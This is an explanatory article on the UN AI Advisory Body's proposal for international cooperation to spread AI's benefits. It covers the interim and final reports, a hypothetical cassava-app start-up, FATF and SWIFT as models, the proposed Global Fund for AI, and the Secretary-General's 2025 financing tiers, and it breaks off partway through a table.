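# The UN AI Advisory Body's Fourth Function: International Cooperation to Spread the Benefits of AI

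## What was the UN's AI Advisory Body, and what problem was it trying to solve?

In December 2023, a United Nations expert group proposed seven functions for the international governance of artificial intelligence. The fourth is to help countries develop, deploy and use AI for economic and societal benefit through cooperation among governments, companies, academia and civil society.

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) set out the fourth function in a single paragraph of its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). Its members returned to the subject in their final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which made seven recommendations. Most of the reasoning behind the function comes earlier in the interim report, where the members explained why they did not expect the benefits of AI to spread by themselves.

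### The members and their instructions

UN Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Recruitment began in 2023, when the UN invited public nominations, including self-nominations, in *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN counted more than 2,000 nominations. Guterres presented the chosen members to the press in New York on 26 October 2023. In his speech, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he first warned that AI expertise was concentrated in "a handful of companies and countries", which could turn digital divides "into chasms". He also warned of disinformation, surveillance and fraud.

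The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 members from 33 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company Alphabet. The members from industry included Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony, and a researcher from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other members included the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, an adviser to the Kenyan government, a lecturer from a digital university in Senegal, and a Franciscan friar who teaches in Rome.

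The Advisory Body's members all served in a personal capacity, so none could commit a government or a company to anything. Both reports carry a notice that the text represents a majority consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Any given sentence is therefore not necessarily the position of Google or Spain, or even of every person who signed.

The terms of reference gave the Advisory Body one year, which the Secretary-General could extend. A first report, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse options for governing AI internationally. A second, due by 31 August 2024, could discuss a new international agency in detail. Members were to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect UN structures as well as "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". A small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy supported the work, and donors paid for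 it outside the regular UN budget. The Advisory Body could only make recommendations. This limit matters more for the fourth function than for some of the others, because helping countries to build and use AI costs money, which the Advisory Body did not have and could not require anyone to provide.

The timetable was tight because Guterres wanted the recommendations to feed into the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024, and into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that states were negotiating for the summit. The UN AI Advisory Body's slides, titled *Governing AI for Humanity* like its two reports, date the first in-person meeting to 7 and 8 December 2023. The interim report came out on 21 December. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor David Kaye (2024) remarked on how quickly the group had produced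 thirty pages, two months after it was formed. The UN (2023) then took comments until 31 March 2024. The members met again in Geneva and Singapore and published the final report on 19 September, three days before heads of state adopted the Compact.

Because the interim report was written in haste, several of its more interesting ideas get only a sentence each, and the reader has to work out how they would fit together.

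### Why the benefits would not spread by themselves

In the interim report, the members discussed opportunities before risks. They proposed to judge success largely by the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on poverty, health, education, climate and other matters that UN members adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. They thought AI was heading in the wrong direction by that measure.

Building AI takes data, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that in late 2023 only well-resourced states and large technology companies had access to all three, so AI development and its rewards were concentrated in a few firms in even fewer states. The Body said freely available models might reduce this concentration, but it left the question open because experts were still debating how much difference such models make and how safe they are.

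The result is an AI divide between the countries and groups that can build, use and profit from AI and those that cannot. The members saw it as part of the older and larger digital divide, citing an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, that more than 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. Without broadband or reliable electricity, people can make little use of AI models.

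That number has fallen. ITU (2026) now estimates that 2 billion people are offline and that 76 per cent of the world's population uses the internet. The drop of 600 million is approximate because ITU revises its past estimates. The gap between rich and poor countries is still very large. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang [王], 2026), a report on the same figures for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, put internet use at 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. Fast 5G mobile networks reach 86 per cent of people in the first group and 4 per cent in the second.

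The members thought closing the gap would take "enablers", the things a country needs before it can build AI or use it well. These include electricity, data, compute, trained people, and a government able to regulate AI and buy it sensibly. The members also called enablers "common rails", which they wanted to balance with "guard rails" to limit the harm to societies. They wanted both because some poorer countries already take part in the AI industry as suppliers of what the interim report calls "cheap and exploitable labour", and more of that kind of participation would not narrow the divide in any sense the members cared about.

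The fourth function rests on the members' view that the world could not rely on current market practices alone, nor on "the benevolence of a handful of technology companies", to supply the enablers. The wording is striking because a Google executive co-chaired the group. The reasoning about markets is familiar from economics. Some valuable uses of AI, such as forecasting extreme weather or monitoring biodiversity, serve people who cannot pay for them or produce benefits that no seller can charge for.

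The interim report asserts the failure of markets more than it demonstrates it, and one of its own success stories is evidence against it. The members praised AI tools that predict the structure of proteins, which over a million researchers were using. The best known of these, AlphaFold, came from Google DeepMind, which gave researchers free access to its predictions, so a company's benevolence did reach many people. The members' claim still holds, because their point was that such benevolence can't be relied on, and a company that gives something away this year may not do so next year. But some figures would have strengthened the claim.

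The UN AI Advisory Body published some figures in 2024, from an analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10 per cent of the grants that a sample of mostly American foundations made to AI projects for the SDGs went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. For private capital the share was 25 per cent, and over nine-tenths of that went to China. The remaining developing countries had 7 per cent of the companies in the sample and received 3 per cent of the funding. The figures are based on where organisations have their headquarters, which is only a rough guide to where their work does good, since a charity in Boston may spend all its money in Malawi. Still, they support the members' view more than the opposite view, and they suggest that philanthropy does not fill the gap either.

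The members expected advances in research to spread some of AI's benefits and new market mechanisms to spread others. For the rest, they wanted governments to act, alone and together, and to find ways to involve companies, universities and civil society groups. UN documents call this multi-stakeholder cooperation. The members pointed to the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit with states, as a possible inspiration.

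National governments can build power lines and train engineers, so one can still ask why the job should be international. The members largely accepted this and put national investment first, with international help as a supplement. They argued that help is needed because the countries furthest behind have the least room in their budgets and face a difficult climate for trade and investment. That seems to me a good reason for aid, but it doesn't settle whether the aid needs a new global arrangement or just more generous versions of the old ones.

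### Missed uses, and models to borrow from

Besides misuse, the members worried about what they called missed uses, meaning failures to use AI or share its benefits "out of an excess of caution". They gave the example of an AI tutor, which raises fair questions about children's privacy and the standing of teachers. But hundreds of millions of students have no access to good education, and keeping the tutor out also harms them. That harm is easy to overlook because nobody reports it as an incident.

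By September 2024 the members had changed their explanation. The final report attributes missed uses to a lack of trust or to missing enablers, such as capacity and effective governance. This changes the remedy. People who miss uses out of caution need to weigh the trade-offs again, but a country that lacks skills and infrastructure needs someone to provide them, which is much closer to what the fourth function is for.

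The idea's obvious weakness is that a missed use of AI does harm only if the use would have worked. The members seem to have seen this, since they listed overuse of AI alongside underuse among the economic risks, and in the final report they asked for experts in each field to rigorously assess claims about AI's benefits.

The members looked to medicine and physics for ways of sharing the benefits. As a short-term example, they cited Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which pools money from donors to get vaccines to poorer countries. They also imagined repositories of AI models that people could adapt to local needs, which would widen access much as generic medicines do. Both ideas would give more people access to the technology without much changing where it is made.

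The body's members thought the more lasting solution was to share the resources needed to build AI. They suggested a "distributed-CERN" for AI, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. Data, compute and talent would be spread over many countries and open to users across the network. The body's members gave no costs for the proposal, and in the final report they conceded that the comparison has limits, because AI calls for a more distributed approach than experimental physics does.

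### Seven functions and no institutions

To decide what international governance should do, the members reviewed existing organisations, from the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency to the climate scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They also looked for gaps in nine current AI initiatives, among them the EU's AI Act and China's rules for AI services. They arrived at seven functions:

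1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it will mean, in the manner of the IPCC.
2. Make the rules of different countries and regions work together, and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries to build AI, deploy it and use it for the good of their economies and societies, by way of multi-stakeholder cooperation across borders.
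5. Promote collaboration on talent, compute, datasets, open-source models and AI-enabled public goods for the SDGs.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Secure compliance and accountability on the basis of norms.

The members arranged the functions by institutional "hardness", from studying AI at the soft end to enforcing rules at the hard end. The fourth function, in the middle, requires more than reports and meetings but does not require the power to punish.

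The list does not include an organisation to do the work. The members wanted to settle the tasks before choosing the institutions, an approach they called "form follows function". They wrote that individual institutions or a network of them could carry out the functions. They called for a new organisational structure to coordinate and supervise, but declined to propose any single model at that stage.

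Listing jobs rather than proposing a new UN agency was a sensible way for 39 people with two months to write to reach agreement, since members who would have fought over an agency could accept a list. It also put off the hardest question about the fourth function, which was how to pay for it. In the interim report, the members asked the public what kind of financing the functions would need but did not offer their own answer.

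## What does the fourth function ask for, and how would it work?

The members left other matters open besides money. Paragraph 66 of the interim report describes the fourth function in three sentences and about 130 words, many of them in a list. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that developers and users, "especially in the Global South", need not only standards for preventing harm but also enablers that let them test AI products and sell them abroad. The members also called for existing legal, financial and technical arrangements to evolve, and for governments to develop public-sector skills.

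The PDF of the UN AI Advisory Body's report gives the function two titles. In the contents list, the task is to facilitate "development and use" of AI through "international cooperation". The heading above paragraph 66 adds "deployment" and makes the cooperation "multi-stakeholder". A web copy of the report has the longer title above an identical paragraph, so only the title varies. The longer title is probably later, because the contents list also lacks a phrase about open-source models that appears in the heading of the fifth function, as if someone had revised the headings without updating the list. The documents don't date either wording, though. The longer title better suits the paragraph, which mentions deployment across borders and multi-stakeholder frameworks. Access Partnership, a consultancy, also uses the longer title in its summary, *United Nations Publishes Interim Report on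 Governing AI for Humanity*.

### What a start-up would get

To illustrate the enablers, suppose a start-up has built a phone app that recognises diseases of cassava, a staple root crop, from photographs of the leaves. The app works well in its home country, and the founders want to test and sell it in two neighbouring countries, one to the east and one to the west.

The list begins with standards for data labelling. An app like this learns from photographs that people have labelled with the name of a disease or the word "healthy". In the eastern country, researchers have thousands of photographs, but they graded the damage from one to five and never named the disease. In the western country, farm advisers used local names, two of which refer to the same virus. The founders can't add either collection to their own without paying someone to relabel it. A labelling standard would give everyone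 the same list of diseases and the same instructions for doubtful cases.

A testing standard would specify which photographs the app is tested on and how to count its mistakes. Without one, a claim of 90 per cent accuracy may mean nothing. If nine plants in ten are healthy, an app that calls every plant healthy is right 90 per cent of the time but never finds a sick one. A ministry that knows this has good reason to distrust results from abroad and demand its own trial, which may take a whole growing season. With a shared test, the founders could prepare for one kind of trial instead of three. They would still need some local photographs, because light and cassava varieties differ. The ministries would also have to agree to accept each other's results, a step the members left out.

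The members were less sure of these standards than paragraph 66 suggests. They asked the public whether common standards for labelling and testing would encourage start-ups to test and deploy in more countries.

Data protection and exchange protocols address legal limits on sharing data. The farmers' photographs come with locations and phone numbers, which the eastern country's privacy law may forbid sending abroad. An exchange protocol is an agreed procedure for sharing such data lawfully. The researchers might delete the phone numbers and blur the locations before sending the photographs. Or the founders might send their model to the researchers' computers and get back only the scores, so that no photograph leaves the country. The members wanted people's data to be both protected and used, but Kaye noted that they offered no formula for cases where those aims conflict.

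Legal liability is also unsettled. If the app calls a sick field healthy and a farmer loses the harvest, the farmer might claim against the start-up, the cooperative that sold the subscription, or the foreign company whose general image model the founders adapted. Until it is clear who would have to pay, an insurer can't set a premium and a careful cooperative won't sign. Liability rules would remove that uncertainty, but the members did not say which rules they wanted. Making the start-up pay for every mistake would protect farmers but could bankrupt the company, while a lenient rule would leave the losses with the farmers, who can least afford them.

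Rules also need somebody to apply them when there is a dispute. If the cooperative stops paying because it thinks the app makes too many mistakes, the founders may have to sue in a foreign court, which could cost more than the contract is worth. A cheap arbitrator whom both sides accept in advance would make it safer to sell on credit. Under the seventh function, the members named the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an inspiration for resolving disputes, but it would be a poor model here because WTO disputes are between states. In *AI Global Governance*, which assesses 17 possible models from a human rights standpoint, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) pointed out that private parties cannot attend or make submissions even when a case directly concerns them.

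The members did not explain what they meant by "business development". For the founders it could mean introductions to cooperatives, or a loan to keep the company going until farmers have sold their harvest and can pay.

All of this depends on public officials. Someone in each ministry has to read the test results, decide whether to allow the app and notice if it gets worse. If nobody can, the ministry will either refuse the app or approve it blindly. Public-sector capacity is the only item in the paragraph that the members called urgent. Officials need it both to use AI well and to take part in the international talks that would produce the other enablers. A country that sends nobody to those talks may end up with a labelling standard that suits wheat and soya. Because creating the other enablers takes skilled officials, training seems a good place to start.

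Common rules should save a small firm proportionally more than a large one, since a multinational can afford lawyers in every country. But the multinational can use the same rules to sell a rival app in the start-up's home market. The example therefore only partly answers Kaye's question about what harmonised rules offer apart from predictability for multinational corporations. The founders would gain overall if they knew cassava and its growers better than their new competitors did.

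### Lessons from finance

The second sentence of paragraph 66 is harder to interpret. The members wanted existing arrangements to anticipate "complex adaptive AI systems of the future", and they thought this would require lessons from "forums such as FATF, SWIFT and equivalent mechanisms". They did not define such systems, but presumably meant ones that keep changing after their developers sell them, so that earlier test results no longer describe them.

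The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. FATF's *More about mutual evaluations* explains that members from other countries assess a country's safeguards and how well they work, and the country has to prove that it complies. An evaluation takes more than a year, ends in a public report and feeds into decisions to put countries on a grey list or a black list (Institute for Financial Integrity, 2026). Receiving 20 or more ratings of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" is one trigger for a closer review by FATF, and the country then has a year to work on the problems. Banks are wary of listed countries, so governments try hard to stay off the lists.

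Peer inspection could help the start-up. The eastern ministry has little reason to trust a test that the founders took in their own country. It would have more reason if its own experts had recently inspected the laboratory and the founders' country stood to lose business from a bad report. Repeated inspections would also suit products that keep changing, if they came often enough. FATF has shortened its cycle from an average of ten years to six, which would still be far too slow for AI. The members of the Advisory Body wanted scientific assessments of AI about every six months.

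FATF's model also has drawbacks. FATF (2022) reported that more than 200 countries and jurisdictions had committed to its standards, but by IFI's count it has only 38 member jurisdictions, so most of those committed to the standards don't belong to the body that sets them. Canales and colleagues recommended against using FATF as a model. They found that its decisions had little accountability or transparency, and that compliance was a heavy burden for smaller organisations and countries. They also noted that banks trying to meet the requirements sometimes refuse customers or whole regions that they consider risky. Similarly, buyers abroad could avoid every app from a country with a poor report, including the founders' app.

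SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a messaging network owned by its member banks. Banks use it to send each other payment instructions, while the money moves through accounts they hold with one another. Because the messages follow common formats, each bank needs only one connection to the network, whereas a hundred banks making separate arrangements with each other would need 4,950. Common standards may also make it easier to share data for AI. If agricultural institutes in 20 countries shared photographs in one format and on one set of privacy terms, the founders would not have to negotiate with each institute in turn.

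Canales and colleagues also found reasons for caution about SWIFT. The way shareholders are represented on its board has tilted its leadership towards the G-10, a group of rich economies, and outsiders cannot take part or complain. Sanctions have also forced SWIFT to disconnect some banks. A shared network for AI could give powerful states the same means of cutting others off, and the countries that relied on it most would lose the most. Canales and colleagues thought some features of SWIFT's governance were worth exploring, but did not recommend it as a model either.

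The members never said which lessons they meant. They came closest earlier in the interim report, where they grouped FATF and SWIFT with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, as bodies that "facilitate commercial flows and address systemic risks". The idea seems to be that strangers trade more readily across borders when someone has already dealt with the risks. That is sensible, but a government couldn't tell from it whether to set up inspections, a network or something else.

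### The timetable

At the end of paragraph 66, the members referred readers to three of the 15 narrower tasks, or subfunctions, in a table. The table lists each subfunction's category and when it might be set up.

| Subfunction | What it would involve | Category | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Access to benefits | Equitable access to AI technology and its benefits, to speed up progress on the SDGs | Enabling | 12–24 months |
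| 5. Capacity building | Programmes and resources for building AI technology and businesses, and for states' ability to govern and promote AI | Enabling | 12–24 months |
| 11. Standard setting | Global consensus on standards for AI use, developed with national standards organisations and updated regularly | Governing | 12–24 months |

The SDGs are part of the fourth function only through subfunction 4. The members did not mention the goals in paragraph 66 itself, and the title refers only to "economic and societal benefit". An app for exporters of cut flowers could easily meet that standard. The cassava app would carry more weight under the SDGs, because cassava feeds poor households and one of the goals is to end hunger.

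The table and the paragraph do not match well. The members included legal liability and dispute resolution among the critical enablers, but neither is in these three subfunctions. Both come under subfunction 13, on enforcement, which the members expected to take more than 36 months and assigned to the sixth function, on risks and emergencies. Yet "liability regimes" appears beside the fourth function in the UN AI Advisory Body's diagram of the seven functions. Data protection is not in any of the 15 subfunctions. Standard setting belongs to both the third and fourth functions.

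The members did not say when their timeline would start. If it started with the interim report in December 2023, the three subfunctions would have been in place by the end of 2025, and liability schemes only after the end of 2026. For at least a year, the founders could have passed a common test and shown the results to a trained official before anyone had settled who pays for a lost harvest.

### Who would do the work

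In paragraph 58, the members assigned responsibility for all seven functions together. At the global level, international organisations, governments and the private sector would bear "primary responsibility". Civil society, including universities and independent scientists, would supply evidence, assess the effects and hold the others to account. The division of labour would differ by function, and the members promised to develop it in the next phase of their work.

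For the fourth function, the members named nobody to write the labelling standard or train the ministry's staff. They came closest when they mentioned national standards organisations in subfunction 11. They also asked the public what kind of mechanism would best support industry's participation. That question is especially difficult for a testing standard, because companies know things about their products that the people writing a test need to know, but they also want a test that their products will pass. The members did not say who would decide if companies and governments disagreed.

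### Rules and shared resources

Readers may confuse the fifth function with the fourth. Under the fifth, the members wanted one or more new mechanisms to give access to data, compute and talent to academic researchers, social entrepreneurs and civil society groups who want to build their own models or evaluate other people's. Paragraph 66, on the fourth function, is more about start-ups and ministries. The members' examples for the fifth function are mostly scientific projects, such as CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER.

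The fourth function, which is mainly about rules and market conditions, would help the founders test and sell their app lawfully across the border. The fifth is about shared resources, so they would turn to it if they lacked the computing power to retrain the app on their neighbours' photographs, or an engineer who knew how.

This difference should make most of the fourth function much cheaper than the fifth. A labelling standard takes meetings and experts' time to produce, but any number of firms can then use it at once. Two teams can't use the same computer chip at the same time, so somebody has to ration compute as well as pay for it. Training officials is the main exception, because every country needs its own trained officials and they tend to leave for better-paid jobs.

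The fourth and fifth functions overlap, however. The members called for capacity-building under both. Subfunction 5, which they assigned to the fourth, includes resources for building AI technology, which seem to fit the fifth better. The only subfunction they assigned to the fifth was joint research and development. A programme that trained a ministry's staff and gave them computing time to practise with would belong to both functions.

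## What did the final report of 2024 make of the fourth function?

In the final report, the Advisory Body divided the fourth function among four of its seven recommendations, left some parts out, and put more weight on shared resources than on the rules that had taken up most of paragraph 66. It made these changes after nine months of comments, some of them hostile.

### What people told the members

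The UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects, with more than 500 participants. Its members wrote that the feedback "largely confirmed" the need for the seven functions. Respondents wanted more on data and cautioned that functions such as enforcement would need treaties first.

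The members gave no breakdown by function, so it is hard to tell how many respondents had the fourth in mind. The deep dives covered agriculture, health, data and standards, among other topics, but none was about trade, finance or small firms. The most relevant comments came from businesses, including small and medium-sized ones in developing countries. They worried that fragmented rules and inconsistent standards made it more expensive to operate across borders, which is the cassava start-up's problem. Many others asked for detailed strategies for pooling resources to build capacity.

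Some organisations published their responses. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) asked for a risk-based approach to AI's possible harms and stressed AI's promise for economic development. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, welcomed the interim report in *PAI's Response to the UN's Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* and pointed to AI that already helps understaffed hospitals read scans. Few people object to benefits in general, and the harder questions were about new institutions and who would pay for them.

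The US government objected to both. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) described a confidential American paper responding to proposals the members had presented to governments on 25 March 2024, six days before public comments closed. These were a public-private partnership to build capacity and share technology in the developing world, a forum outside the UN for harmonising technical standards, and a global fund starting with $10 billion. The Americans thought any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature until somebody had shown where existing UN agencies fell short. They noted that the UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNESCO and ITU were already exploring ways to build capacity, and suggested that the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) consider how AI could improve food security.

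I think this objection has some force. FAO could sensibly write a standard for labelling photographs of cassava without a new global body. But that standard wouldn't help a start-up that reads X-rays, and the fact that agencies are exploring capacity-building doesn't show that they do enough of it. The American position has since hardened. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as AFP (2026) reported.

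### Where the members gave ground

The members did not mention the American paper in the final report, so its influence can only be inferred. They did ask for much less money. By September the $10 billion start-up fund had become an "indicative" $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated goods and services. At that rate the fund would take between ten and nearly 29 years to reach $10 billion. The members did not show how they arrived at the range, which was still well above the $100 million in start-up money that Lynch found in an April draft of the Global Digital Compact.

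The UN AI Advisory Body also limited what the money was for. It called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. The members knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million renting chips for one three-month training run. The whole annual fund would pay for five to 14 such runs. They noted that owning the chips would have cost far less, but even so, a fund of this size could not enable many countries to build large models.

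The members said that the UN should not add to the many existing AI standards and should, for now, only provide a forum for discussing and agreeing on them. They also decided against recommending an international AI agency because they found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. They wrote that they approached the fund "with humility", given the strength of market forces and geopolitical competition.

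But the members still recommended a scientific panel, a fund, a capacity network and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, which covers most of what the Americans had called premature. The Americans had also said that nobody had shown a gap, and the members tried to show one, at least in funding. The UN's Joint SDG Fund received $57.7 million in 2023, and its stream for digital transformation had paid for one project, worth $250,000, which ITU and UNDP shared. The members concluded that no global fund had both the scale and the mandate to build AI capacity.

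Those figures support the members' claim, but they also cast doubt on a new fund that would rely partly on companies. The private sector had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. The members also cited a World Bank partnership that had invested $10.7 billion in digital development in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022. They did not explain why donors couldn't add AI to that partnership's work instead of creating a new fund.

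### Where each part went

The final report's diagram of the seven functions reduces the fourth to a label about facilitating development and use, with a liability regime and cross-border training and testing of models. The recommendations don't follow the diagram. The table traces each part of the original function.

| Part of the fourth function | Where it went | What the members proposed |
|---|---|---|
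| Standards for labelling and testing | Recommendation 3, AI standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, and a search for gaps |
| Public-sector skills | Recommendation 4, capacity development network | Training for officials who govern AI |
| Testing of products | Recommendations 4 and 5 | Sandboxes, benchmarks and testing tools |
| Access to other enablers | Recommendation 5, Global Fund for AI, partly through the network | Compute, data and models for those who can't get them otherwise |
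| Data protection and exchange | Recommendation 6, global AI data framework | Model agreements, data trusts and data marketplaces |
| Legal liability | No recommendation | A label in the diagram |
| Dispute resolution | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Business development | Nowhere | Nothing under that name |
| Lessons from FATF and SWIFT | Thoughts on future institutions | Praise for FATF's peer reviews; nothing on SWIFT |

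The word "liability" occurs only in the diagram, but the members complained that remedies for harm are often absent. They listed coordinating such remedies among the possible tasks of the international agency they had decided not to recommend. In a footnote, they suggested that governments and others might debate whether every AI system should be traceable to a legal actor who can take responsibility for it. The delay is consistent with the interim report's timetable, but it leaves open who pays for a lost harvest.

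The bigger change is in who would benefit. Paragraph 66 was about developers who want to test products and sell them abroad. Under Recommendation 4, the network would make trainers, compute and data available to researchers and "social entrepreneurs" working on local uses in the public interest, who are roughly the people the fifth function was for. The founders might qualify as social entrepreneurs at home, but nothing in the recommendation would help them sell across the border. The members seem to have merged much of the fourth function into the fifth, keeping the expensive measures but dropping some of the cheaper ones.

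The members finally explained that they admired FATF for its peer reviews and the effect of those reviews on reputations. They also described an arrangement closer to what the founders need. Under the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Ministries could accept each other's AI tests in the same way. But the members offered this as a lesson for future institutions and did not include it in Recommendation 3.

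### Standards and data

The standards exchange would bring together standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the proposed scientific panel. The UN AI Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international bodies by mid-2024, up from three in 2018. Many of their terms, such as "fairness" and "safety", have no agreed definition. The exchange would keep a register, debate the standards and identify what was missing. ITU and the other main standards bodies could start with a joint summit and then meet every year.

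The founders could look up which test applied to their app. If no test existed, the exchange could point out the gap, but somebody else would have to write the standard. This is a much smaller service than paragraph 66 described, but the standards bodies might agree to it.

An agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which writes model laws for countries to adopt if they wish, would start work on the data framework. The framework would set out definitions and principles, then add model contracts and technical arrangements one at a time. None of this would have to be binding, and national privacy laws would not change.

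The most useful idea here is the data trust. Farmers would put their photographs under the control of trustees, decide together who may use them and for what, and keep their legal rights. The trustees could then let the start-up train on the photographs but refuse an insurer that wanted to identify risky farms. This partly answers Kaye's complaint that the interim report had no formula for both protecting and using data. The idea depends on competent, honest trustees and on laws that recognise such trusts, which many countries would have to pass.

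### How the network and the fund would operate

The capacity development network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, with at least one or two in each region. Universities and companies could join through the nearest centre. The members thought the International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss initiative, could help start the network, along with two centres that already worked with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The UN's AI office would handle strategy and help arrange access to compute, while individual centres would lead particular kinds of training or host the computing hardware.

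Suppose the founders want to retrain their model on photographs from the western country. They would apply to a centre in their region, which might find them time on a computer elsewhere in the network. They could then try the app in a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing products before release, where officials could learn alongside them. The members wanted this practical training because they thought AI experts who don't know a field often build things that fail outside the laboratory. The network would also offer online courses and fellowships in universities and technology companies.

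Much of the compute would come from sharing idle machines. This is cheaper than buying new ones, but the members acknowledged that different kinds of hardware don't work together easily, and that urgent jobs such as weather forecasts must keep their priority. Sharing would therefore suit a start-up that could wait for a free night, but not a ministry that needed an answer during an outbreak of crop disease.

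The Global Fund for AI would pay for some of this. It was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving a minimum of capacity to countries without other means of getting it, without trying to change what the most advanced countries have. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or services. The fund would use these to provide shared computers, testing tools, datasets and a library of models, often through the network, and would monitor the results independently. The members gave the example of a small or medium-sized model that could train farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

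The board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies, with advice from scientists. The Advisory Body wanted it to learn from CERN, Gavi and the Global Fund that fights HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The AI office would publish a list of priorities each year and aim to fund the first projects within six months of being set up. The Advisory Body also hoped the money would encourage countries with different regulations to develop common templates for governing data and models. The fund could therefore help with the fourth function's work on rules by giving governments a reason to agree.

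The donated services are a weak point. A cloud company could give computing time at little cost, value it at the list price, and gain customers who have learned to work only on its machines. The members asked for independent oversight of such gifts but did not say how the fund should value them or keep users free to switch providers. Because the fund is meant to reduce dependence on a few companies, both questions seem important enough to settle before it accepts any donated services.

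### What the experts expected

The members also had a survey on what AI might do for development. The UN technology envoy's office asked more than 1,000 people to respond between 9 and 21 August 2024, and 121 from 38 countries did. The UN AI Advisory Body reported that 46 per cent of respondents thought AI was likely to have a major positive impact on the SDGs in high- and upper-middle-income countries within three years. For poorer countries, 21 per cent thought so, and about four in ten thought such an impact was at least ten years away.

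The gap was wider for science, at about 70 per cent against 28, and narrower for economic activity, at about 50 against 32. Two-thirds expected AI to do nothing to reduce inequality within or between countries, whether rich or poor.

Respondents who knew about poorer countries also rated how much each of 13 barriers added to the difficulties of those countries compared with richer ones. The scale ran from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important").

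| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Poorer technological or communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| Less access to compute | 4.44 |
| Less ability to train people to develop new models | 4.38 |
| Less ability to keep trained people | 4.37 |
| Less ability to train people to use existing models | 4.30 |
| More difficulty collecting new data | 4.28 |
| Less access to existing datasets | 4.17 |
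| Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
| Less ability to combine fragmented data | 3.91 |
| Lack of partnership between domestic actors | 3.86 |
| Lack of partnership with regional or international actors | 3.80 |
| Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 |
| Lack of international governance, interoperability or standards | 3.71 |

Among respondents' concerns, the lack of the common rules at the centre of paragraph 66 came last, while infrastructure, compute and skills came first. This seems to support the members' decision to concentrate on shared resources, but more than half of the respondents still considered the lack of rules important. The wording of the question also made a low result for rules more likely, because missing international standards cause trouble in rich countries too. They could be a serious obstacle everywhere and still add little to the difference between rich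 and poor.

At most about 12 per cent of the people invited to take the survey replied, and the invitations went out mainly through the networks of the Advisory Body and other parts of the UN. People who believed in the project were probably more likely to answer. The survey asked only about positive effects. Only 78 respondents claimed to know about poorer countries, so the 46 and 21 per cent figures come from different groups, and some of the gap between them may reflect who answered.

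The survey can show what a group of informed people considered important in August 2024, but not whether they were right about the SDGs, and the three years they were asked about don't end until August 2027. It also can't have prompted the fund or the capacity-building partnership, because the members had presented both to governments five months earlier.

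## What has been built or paid for since?

While the Advisory Body was at work in 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States drafted resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which passed in March with more than 120 co-sponsors, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China drafted resolution 78/311, adopted in July, which deals entirely with AI capacity-building. It calls for training, technical help and a fair, non-discriminatory business environment, which is close to what paragraph 66 proposed for start-ups. Neither resolution is binding or came with funding.

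In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, heads of state promised partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and compute. The final text dropped the $100 million in start-up money that was in the April draft. It did not create a fund, and only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's idea for one into account.

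### The Secretary-General's plan

Guterres responded in July 2025 with the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", because a country with unreliable electricity can't attract the same kinds of finance as one with a start-up industry.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
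|---|---|---|
| 0. AI nascent | Weak power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1. AI experimenters | Some computers in universities or ministries, first pilot projects | Much the same as tier 0 |
| 2. AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups | Philanthropy mixed with development banks and public-private partnerships |
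| 3. AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in business and public services | A similar mix |
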